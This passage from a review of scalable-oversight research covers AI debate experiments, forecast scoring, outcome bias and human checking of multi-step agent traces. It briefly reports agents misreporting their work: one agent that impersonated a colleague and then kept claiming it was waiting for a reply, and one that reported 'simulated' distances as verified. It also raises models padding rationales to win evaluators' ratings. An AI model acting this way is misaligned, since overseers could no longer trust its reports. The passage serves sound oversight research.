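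Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell which story was real.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often have prior opinions about public health, but rarely about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave an initial answer, read arguments from one or two GPT-4o advocates with access to reference sources, questioned the advocates, and answered again.

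Over 448 sessions in each format, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. The Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so judges' stated confidence after consultancy was less informative than a constant 50%.

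Debate's advantage in final accuracy was 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and about 5 among sceptics. The benefit may depend on who is judging, but chance could also explain the difference.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or took part in a consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

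The paper's 507 participants were spread over five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80. No group answered twice without AI input, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering. Of the 92 people, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If those 23 people had switched regardless of which answer they held, accuracy would still have risen by about four points, because more than half of the group started out wrong. That leaves about 12 points for the debate to explain.

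The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p is about 0.25). The groups differ more clearly in how much their accuracy changed, but the debate group started with more wrong answers to correct. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

Consultancy raised judges' confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

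The table compares the human experiments. Where the second column has two figures, they are the starting accuracies of the consultancy and debate groups, in that order.

| What people judged | Without advocates | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories they could open for up to five minutes | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Hidden stories, human advocates | – | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 advocates | – | 80% | 78% |
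| Hidden stories, AI advocates selected for persuasiveness | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4%, 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology claims | 51.3%, 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In all of these consultancies, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the adviser may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Real assistants are often right much more than half the time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with a single unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people alone.

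The COVID-19 data allow a rough test of how much this matters. Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of the 218 sessions where the consultant was right, but in only 37% of the 230 sessions where it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant,

accuracy = share of right consultants × 84% + share of wrong consultants × 37%.

With a consultant that was right 70% of the time, judges would be about 70% accurate, the same as with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would be 79% accurate, although a judge who accepted everything it said would be 90% accurate. The objection is therefore serious for anyone comparing overall accuracy.

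Making the consultant wrong less often wouldn't by itself change the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accept. Judges accepted 63% of the answers from consultants who defended the wrong one, while in debates the wrong answer won only 30% of the time. But judges also rejected the right answer in 30% of debates, compared with 16% of consultancies where the consultant defended it. A developer who mostly fears approving wrong answers would prefer debate, while one with a very reliable assistant might not.

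Signal detection theory suggests that debate did more than make judges less agreeable. The consultancy rates imply a sensitivity of z(0.84) − z(0.63), or about 0.67. Judges with that sensitivity and no leaning towards the consultant would have been right about 63% of the time, still well short of the 70% they achieved with debate. (This pools judges and claims that differed a lot, so it is only approximate.)

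Another fairer baseline gives the judge a consultant for each answer but doesn't let the consultants respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for this "double consultancy" with an AI judge.

| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
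| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, nearly all of that advantage came from hearing a case for each answer. On the hard ones, the exchange between debaters may have contributed almost four points. Much of the benefit attributed to debate in experiments could therefore come from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the exchange.

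### When the evaluator can see everything

In the hidden-story experiments, debate might help judges because the opponents expose bad arguments, or simply because they show judges more of the hidden text. Tasks without hidden information can help separate these explanations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of task, using weaker models to evaluate stronger ones. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the source text. In others, such as mathematics, coding and logic, the debaters were more capable than the evaluator. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. But on tasks without this information gap, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate didn't consistently beat an AI evaluator that answered the question itself. It could reduce accuracy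 when the evaluator was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

This agrees with the early human experiments, in which arguments added nothing once judges had the excerpts and some access to the story. Much of debate's benefit seems to come from showing judges information they couldn't otherwise see. When judges can already see everything, the opposing debater has to help in some other way.

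Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its own solution, which avoids the objection about assigned answers. A critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI evaluator, which could see the whole problem and solution, gave a verdict. Adding the critic improved verdicts in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while the false negative rate barely changed.

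The critic helped only when it was better than the AI evaluator at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the evaluator checked what it said. In one pair where the critic didn't help, the evaluator showed signs of checking the work itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after full consultancies, but only 31% after full debates, where it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead. When the critic did help, it could point to something specific, such as an input that made the program fail.

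Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the whole benefit came from a single independent critique. The two conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs of models are too few to establish them as a rule.

It is also risky to assume that people would respond as these models did. Carro and colleagues used the same kind of debates for people and models. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Both models could already answer many of the questions, whereas the human judges started with an accuracy below 50%.

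### A flaw that neither side can find

An opponent can expose a mistake only if they can locate it. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case where they can't, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. One debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The opponent knows the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but neither debater can find it.

Suppose a debater's argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one step. An opponent who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw. The opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. A judge who can't tell these cases apart will either accept false conclusions by trusting long arguments or reject true ones by distrusting them.

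In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced a theoretical debate protocol called doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. The protocol did not solve the problem of long arguments whose flaws are too hard to find.

The same three researchers addressed that problem in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. This lets the estimator express serious doubt about the whole argument without identifying a false claim. For example, if it gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100). The prover can then challenge particular estimates, and the debate continues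 on those smaller claims.

The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates can't change its conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, because it would have had a 90% chance of being sound if the estimator had said 99.9% for each step instead of 99%. Few people could tell those two levels of certainty apart for a single step, so an argument like this would need several independent lines of support before anyone could safely rely on it.

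None of the human debate experiments tests this problem, because their stories are short and a quotation or two can often settle a question. A 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues came closer by showing each judge only one step of an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that the method caught some invalid arguments, but that judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

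### People who get a check wrong

Formal analyses of debate often treat a person's answer to a small question as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead allow the person to make mistakes. They start from interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks for details and checks them. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

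In the main example, a conference organiser asks a model whether a schedule is free of conflicts, then checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. The model can't know in advance which requirements the organiser will choose, so a persuasive explanation doesn't reduce the chance of finding a conflict.

In such a review, an organiser who overlooks conflicts needs more checks, and each extra check is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bad schedule violates a tenth of a long list of requirements. An organiser who never makes mistakes needs 29 random checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5% (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If the organiser overlooks one conflict in five, each check catches a bad schedule only 8% of the time, so they need 36 checks. If they also see a nonexistent conflict in 1% of checks, a perfectly good schedule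 has only a 70% chance of passing all 36.

Each extra check tires evaluators and leaves less time and attention for the others, but smaller checks can also be easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues work out when this ease outweighs the added fatigue. In one example, five small randomised checks of a matrix multiplication meet the targets for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. The result depends on how much mental effort the researchers assumed each task would take.

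Their simulations used language models in both roles, so human error rates have to come from other sources. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, for example, rejected 26% of correct assertions about short functions. If a review required five independent checks with that error rate, correct work would pass all five only 22% of the time.

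## Stochasticity: judging forecasts and single runs

Every question in the debate experiments already had an answer when the judge began. Other judgments of AI work concern outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as whether a forecast event will happen or whether an agent will succeed on its next run. Because a good decision can turn out badly and a poor one well, an evaluator who judges by the result will sometimes be wrong even with all the relevant facts.

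### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster gives it a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Chance | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.6 | Advantage of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
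| Average | | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The worse forecaster scores better 30% of the time, and by a wide margin when it happens. The better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.01, while its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. With independent events of this kind, the expected advantage reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after

(1.96 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 320 events.

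Even then, the evaluator has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that to 80% would take about 660 events. The worse forecaster is ahead 35% of the time after ten events and 12% of the time after 100.

Larger differences in skill take fewer events to detect. If the second forecaster had said 0.5, about 80 events would be enough to reach the same threshold. This helps explain why rules of thumb vary. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation of a perfect forecaster and a noisy one, in which even 100 questions could reveal a significant difference less than half the time. A commenter replied that the simulated difference in skill may have been small.

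All these figures depend on the outcomes being recorded correctly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the answers months later. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found that two were reversed and two belonged to questions that the system should have cancelled.

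Small error rates like this matter when the difference between forecasters is also small. If 2% of outcomes in the example were recorded the wrong way round, the evaluator would need about 460 events instead of 320. At 5%, the evaluator would need about 930, because the event would appear to happen 68% of the time, making the 0.6 forecast look less wrong and the 0.7 forecast look slightly too high.

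### Reading the forecaster's reasons

An evaluator who can't wait for hundreds of events can read the forecaster's explanation instead. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities and often wrote a short rationale.

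In the final season, other forecasters who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist of good forecasting practice. The researchers compared the average ratings with a score based on 60 "markers", such as using statistics from past cases or oversimplifying the situation. They used GPT-4o to judge how clearly each marker appeared in a rationale, then combined the results using a statistical model fitted to earlier seasons.

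The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy. The percentages, calculated from these correlations, show roughly how often the higher-scoring of two forecasts or forecasters would be the more accurate one, assuming that scores and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution.

| What people judged | Human ratings | Model-scored markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | .07 (52%) | .23 (57%) |
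| Forecasters, tournament | .40 (63%) | .50 (67%) |
| Single forecasts, second study | .19 (56%) | .16 (55%) |
| Forecasters, second study | .33 (61%) | .46 (65%) |

In the tournament, human ratings of single forecasts were barely better than a coin toss. Each rating was the average of at least three people's opinions, and pairs of raters agreed only modestly (average correlation of .33), so one person would probably have done even worse.

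Chance limits how high any of these correlations can be. Suppose half of a large set of forecasts are like the 0.7 in the example and half are like the 0.6. Even if an evaluator always knew which forecasts were better, their judgments would have a correlation of only about .03 with the Brier scores, because most of the variation in scores comes from whether the events happened. If each forecaster made 100 independent forecasts and the evaluator used their average scores, the correlation would rise to about .33. This averaging is the main reason correlations are higher for forecasters than for single forecasts. A low correlation for single forecasts therefore does not by itself show that evaluators read badly.

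But the human ratings and the markers were compared with the same outcomes, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between .07 and .23. Raters also seem to have neglected useful evidence. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, such as flatly stating that an event "will" happen, which was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast after controlling for the other markers. Their ratings correlated at .62 with length (the square root of the word count), though length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts.

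The gap probably overstates this neglect because the comparison was unequal. Raters saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability and could check whether the two were consistent, so part of the gap comes from partial observability. The combined marker score was also fitted to predict accuracy, whereas people rated usefulness. GPT-4o may also have learned during training how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out.

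The second study's questions resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, which reduces the last concern. It used different forecasters and questions, and people rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. For single forecasts, these ratings did slightly better than the markers. For forecasters, the markers did clearly better, whereas their lead in the tournament had not been statistically significant (p = 0.097). Ratings again rose with rationale length (.53). The preference for longer rationales therefore looks more general than people's poor performance on single forecasts.

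People wrote all of these rationales, so Karvetski and colleagues' correlations can't serve as estimates for AI-written ones. The effect of chance still applies to AI forecasts because it doesn't depend on who made the forecast. The preference for length may well carry over too, and could do more harm. Longer rationales take people more effort, and in the tournament the forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate overall (.24). A model can easily add another page of facts, and training it on evaluators' ratings would reward it for doing so. The markers could also stop predicting accuracy if models learned to imitate careful reasoning.

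### Judging a decision by its result

People who know how a decision turned out tend to give the result too much weight when they judge the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

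The students already knew the odds, so the result gave them no relevant information. The researchers asked eight of them whether outcomes should affect such ratings, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

A later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. People rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was rated 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also depended on the result of a gamble that was turned down. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

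*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only replication of the original study. Each person saw just one outcome, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer to be consistent, as many of the original students had. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

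Unlike the students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes shouldn't count, and this group showed the bias too. Telling evaluators to ignore the result might therefore correct a common misconception without removing the bias.

These experiments give unusually clean evidence about chance because the researchers changed only the outcome. They don't provide false positive or false negative rates, since people rated decisions rather than approving or rejecting them. In the replication, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of the scale even after a death. The researchers also held the odds fixed within each comparison, so the experiments can't show whether evaluators make more errors as the role of chance grows. The decisions being rated were made by people, not AI systems.

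The closest evidence about AI comes from *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). In its naval strategy game, 26 players divided aircraft between attack and defence with advice from two AI agents. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, and often blamed the wrong adviser. But a game included up to seven decisions, each affecting the next, and players had to work out from the final result which decision had gone wrong. The study therefore can't separate the effect of chance from the effects of delayed feedback and linked decisions.

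### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can be relevant when the decision-maker knew something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the traveller whose AI agent booked the tight connection in Madrid doesn't know whether this connection works 90% or 60% of the time and considers both equally likely. Missing the second flight lowers the chance that the 90% figure is right from 50% to 20%, while catching it raises that chance to 60%.

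A traveller who knows that a connection works 90% of the time should judge the booking the same way whether or not they make the connection. How much an outcome should count therefore depends on what else the evaluator knows. An evaluator with little other information should not ignore a failure. An agent could help by reporting the odds it relied on, if the evaluator has some reason to trust them.

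Evaluators who decide before there is a result, such as when choosing between research plans, avoid outcome bias but may not know what each plan will lead to.

### Scoring AI forecasters

Developers can test an AI forecaster on future events, but they may have to wait months or years for the answers. Backtesting is faster because they ask the model about past events that it supposedly doesn't know about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtesting can make a model look better than it is.

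The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had a similar flaw.

Search tools can also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology still featured prominently, though it became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. Adding more questions of the same kind won't correct a score inflated by such leaks, because the inflation isn't due to luck.

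Chance causes a different problem when many questions depend on the same event. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether the events in a long series all have a probability of two-thirds or all have a probability of one-third. A cautious forecaster says 50% each time, which is the best forecast without seeing the coin. Two bold forecasters guess the result of the toss, so one always says two-thirds and the other always says one-third.

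The conclusion, reached with a logarithmic score, also holds for Brier scores. The bold forecaster who guessed the coin correctly averages 0.22 and the other bold forecaster averages 0.33. Someone who bets on the coin will average 0.28 over many such contests, which is worse than the cautious forecaster's 0.25. But in a single long contest, one of the bold forecasters almost always wins. Adding questions that depend on the same coin makes this more certain, so the 320 events in the earlier calculation must be independent.

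In a real test, the coin could be an election. If a developer compares many models and keeps the top scorer, they may select one that was overconfident about the outcome that happened to occur, much as picking the best-rated of 16 drafts selects for the reviewer's mistakes. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, so that one event can't determine every result. They note that it's unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind.

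Scores are also hard to compare across different sets of questions. If events happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If they happen 5% of the time, always saying 5% scores 0.0475 but takes no more skill. An AI system could therefore appear to beat a group of people just because its questions were about rarer events.

Bosse and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same questions about events in late 2025 and collecting the background research before the events happened. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so always forecasting 29% would have scored about 0.207. All three models did clearly better than that, and newer models have since replaced them. These scores don't show how the models compare with people, because no people forecast the full set of questions.

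How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters, often called superforecasters, is disputed. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* responds to an article arguing that AI systems are catching up with superforecasters. Hatch says the only leaderboard that compares the two is ForecastBench, and that its superforecaster predictions are two years old and answered different questions from those now put to AI models. Hatch was writing for Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The objection is still reasonable, but the difference in questions could also make the AI systems look worse than they are, since their questions might have been harder.

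### Approving an agent after one run

The same AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, because models usually generate text partly at random and the websites, tools and people they interact with also vary. An evaluator judging one finished product, such as a function that works, can largely ignore this variation, but it matters a great deal if they use one good run to approve the agent for future work.

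A stricter standard is success on all of k runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it will succeed on all of eight runs with probability

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Two agents can have the same 90% average across many tasks but differ in how consistently they succeed on each one. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, it has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a given task. Another agent might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, so it would succeed on all eight runs for 90% of the tasks. An evaluator needs repeated runs of each task to tell these agents apart. The second agent is safe to use if someone can identify the tasks it always fails, while the first might fail on any of them.

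Repeated runs also affect an evaluator's two error rates. Suppose the evaluator wants to approve agents that succeed 95% of the time and reject agents that succeed 60% of the time.

| Requirement for approval | False positive rate (60% agent approved) | False negative rate (95% agent rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| One run, successful | 60% | 5% |
| Three runs, all successful | 22% | 14% |
| Eight runs, all successful | 2% | 34% |
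| Eight runs, at least seven successful | 11% | 6% |

An evaluator who watches one run and judges it correctly will still approve the unreliable agent 60% of the time. Requiring eight successes in eight runs prevents nearly all of these wrong approvals, but rejects a third of the reliable agents. Allowing one failure in eight is a better compromise unless a single failure would be very harmful.

Even a perfect record can be weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to see 29 successes in a row.

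These calculations assume that the evaluator recognises every failure and that the test runs resemble later work. If all eight runs misread the same ambiguous date, or share another defect that the evaluator does not notice, they will all appear to succeed.

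## Sequential dependence: checking long chains of agent actions

An agent's job may take dozens of actions, many of which use the results of earlier ones. Long jobs are hard to check partly because there is more to read and more that can go wrong, even when the steps are independent. Sequential dependence is a separate factor that can make an early error easier or harder to find.

### An error at step 4

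Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and makes a mistake at step 4, and an evaluator reads five steps at random.

If the mistake makes every later step look wrong, 17 of the 20 steps show a problem. Only three look fine, so an evaluator who checks any five steps will see at least two that look wrong. For example, an agent that opens the wrong spreadsheet might produce repeated error messages about missing columns.

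Suppose an agent copies an exchange rate incorrectly in step 4 of a 20-step task, then does 16 faultless calculations with it. Only step 4 reveals the mistake, because the later steps are valid given the wrong rate. An evaluator who reads 5 steps chosen at random has a 25% chance of reading step 4. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to read 19 steps.

Now suppose the agent converts 20 unrelated invoices and gets only the fourth one wrong. Nothing depends on step 4, but someone who reads steps at random still has a 25% chance of finding the mistake. For that reader, silent dependence leaves the chance of finding an error unchanged but makes missing it more serious, because 17 results are wrong instead of one.

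Dependence does make errors harder to find for an evaluator who checks steps against each other. If the agent copied a wrong exchange rate from step 4 into every later invoice, those invoices would all agree, like the hotel and flight dates in the Lisbon example. A single wrong rate would stand out if the agent had looked up the rate separately for each invoice.

Longer jobs are more likely to contain a mistake, and an evaluator who reads only a few steps is less likely to find it. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, a ten-step job is free of errors 35% of the time and a 20-step job only 12% of the time. If an 80-step job contains one mistake, an evaluator who reads five steps at random has only a 6% chance of reading the step that contains it.

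In all of these examples, an evaluator who read the first five steps would catch a mistake at step 4, so it is useful to know where agents' errors usually begin.

### Where errors enter and how they spread

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of AI agents answering research questions. An AI model read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that contributed to the failure. In the question-answering runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, about step 4 of a 20-step run. The failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later.

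Many of these errors persisted because the agents kept relying on a false belief, which happened in 74 of the 95 runs. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if the message had reached Alex.

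In 68 of the 95 runs, however, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 36 of these, the evidence appeared only after the error had occurred. The agents acted on the evidence in just seven runs. In 19 others they acknowledged it and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A person who read the whole trace would therefore often have more than one chance to catch the error. The study didn't test people, so we don't know whether they would do better than the agents.

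An evaluator also shouldn't assume that an agent has fixed a problem because it changed course. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the false belief or other faulty state. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from early errors. The AI model's annotations are also uncertain. In 66% of the shorter runs but only 45% of the longer ones, they fell within one step of the "decisive" mistake that human annotators marked. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the model marked where the error originated, while the humans marked a mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the origin earlier than the decisive mistake, usually because a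 plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption.

### People checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

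In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Together, the person and agent failed in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. These failure rates are not false positive rates, because a person could notice a problem and still fail to fix it.

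The aquarium task shows how a silent error can affect later steps. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and used the estimate in its calculation. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary linked statements about the answer to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. But the tasks differed between summaries, so the type of summary may not explain the whole difference. Participants could answer that they had too little information,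 so not every incorrect verdict was an approval.

In the third study, 12 new participants compared the ordinary trace with a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display. Readers can also use the published averages to calculate each of the two kinds of error.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
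|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The false positive rate was 46% with both displays. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants judged right answers more accurately. They became more confident in their wrong approvals. They also seemed to find errors faster, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

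### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study approved wrong answers, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A logical process is weak evidence of a correct answer when steps depend on each other, because each step can still follow from the previous ones after an early error. For example, a plan to look up the youth price, multiply it by the number of visits and compare the total with the cost of a pass is sensible whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

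Participants in the third study often checked the parts that were easiest to verify. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, for example, but a calculation can be right even if its inputs are wrong.

The new display could also repeat the agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote its annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green check mark if the trace incorrectly listed it as met. They suggest that these check marks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence.

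Hiding the process would cause other problems. Some participants found the specification confusing because it separated facts from the steps that had produced them. They averaged 525 seconds per task with it, compared with about 390 with each of the other summaries, and returned to the full trace more often. One participant said seeing an early error was useful because it showed that everything after it was unreliable.

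These studies varied how the researchers displayed the agent's work, not how much its steps depended on each other. They show that people approve wrong answers from multi-step work, but not how many of those approvals were due to dependence between steps.

### Locating the first wrong step

Showing how steps connect can help when people can check each step directly. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and participants who thought a solution was wrong had to identify the faulty step.

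Participants detected 73.5% of errors in plain text and 80.6% when the display highlighted key numbers and showed one step at a time. They detected 85.6% with a graph whose lines connected each result to the values behind it. The solutions had the same content in every format, so neither their length nor how much their steps depend on each other explains the improvement. The five-point difference between the highlighted text and the graph roughly estimates the benefit of showing the connections, although the graph also replaced sentences with a diagram. The study provides less evidence about how often people reject correct solutions, because the researchers drew from 450 flawed solutions and only 50 correct ones.

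The graph was the best of these formats, but the flowchart of the web agent's actions was the worst of the three summaries in the second study. A likely reason is that the graph contained the numbers, so a reader could redo each calculation. The flowchart named the agent's actions, and a reader had to open screenshots to check whether the agent had carried them out properly.

Without such help, people may not be able to tell which parts of a model's reasoning affected later parts. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about models' reasoning on simple maths problems. Each question marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change what the model wrote at the marked point. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

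This result concerns how a model produces text, which can differ from the logic of the argument. In one question, the marked sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres. The correct choice was an instruction to break the problem down, rather than the earlier sentence that gave this distance. An evaluator could misjudge that influence and still check the arithmetic perfectly. The result matters more to someone who wants to know why a model made an error than to someone who only needs to know whether its answer is right.

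### Moving the error while keeping the length fixed

An error near the start of a task can affect more steps than one near the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8, 12 and 16 steps. The researchers therefore placed the agent's error early, in the middle or late, and compared checking only at the end with checking at several points during the task.

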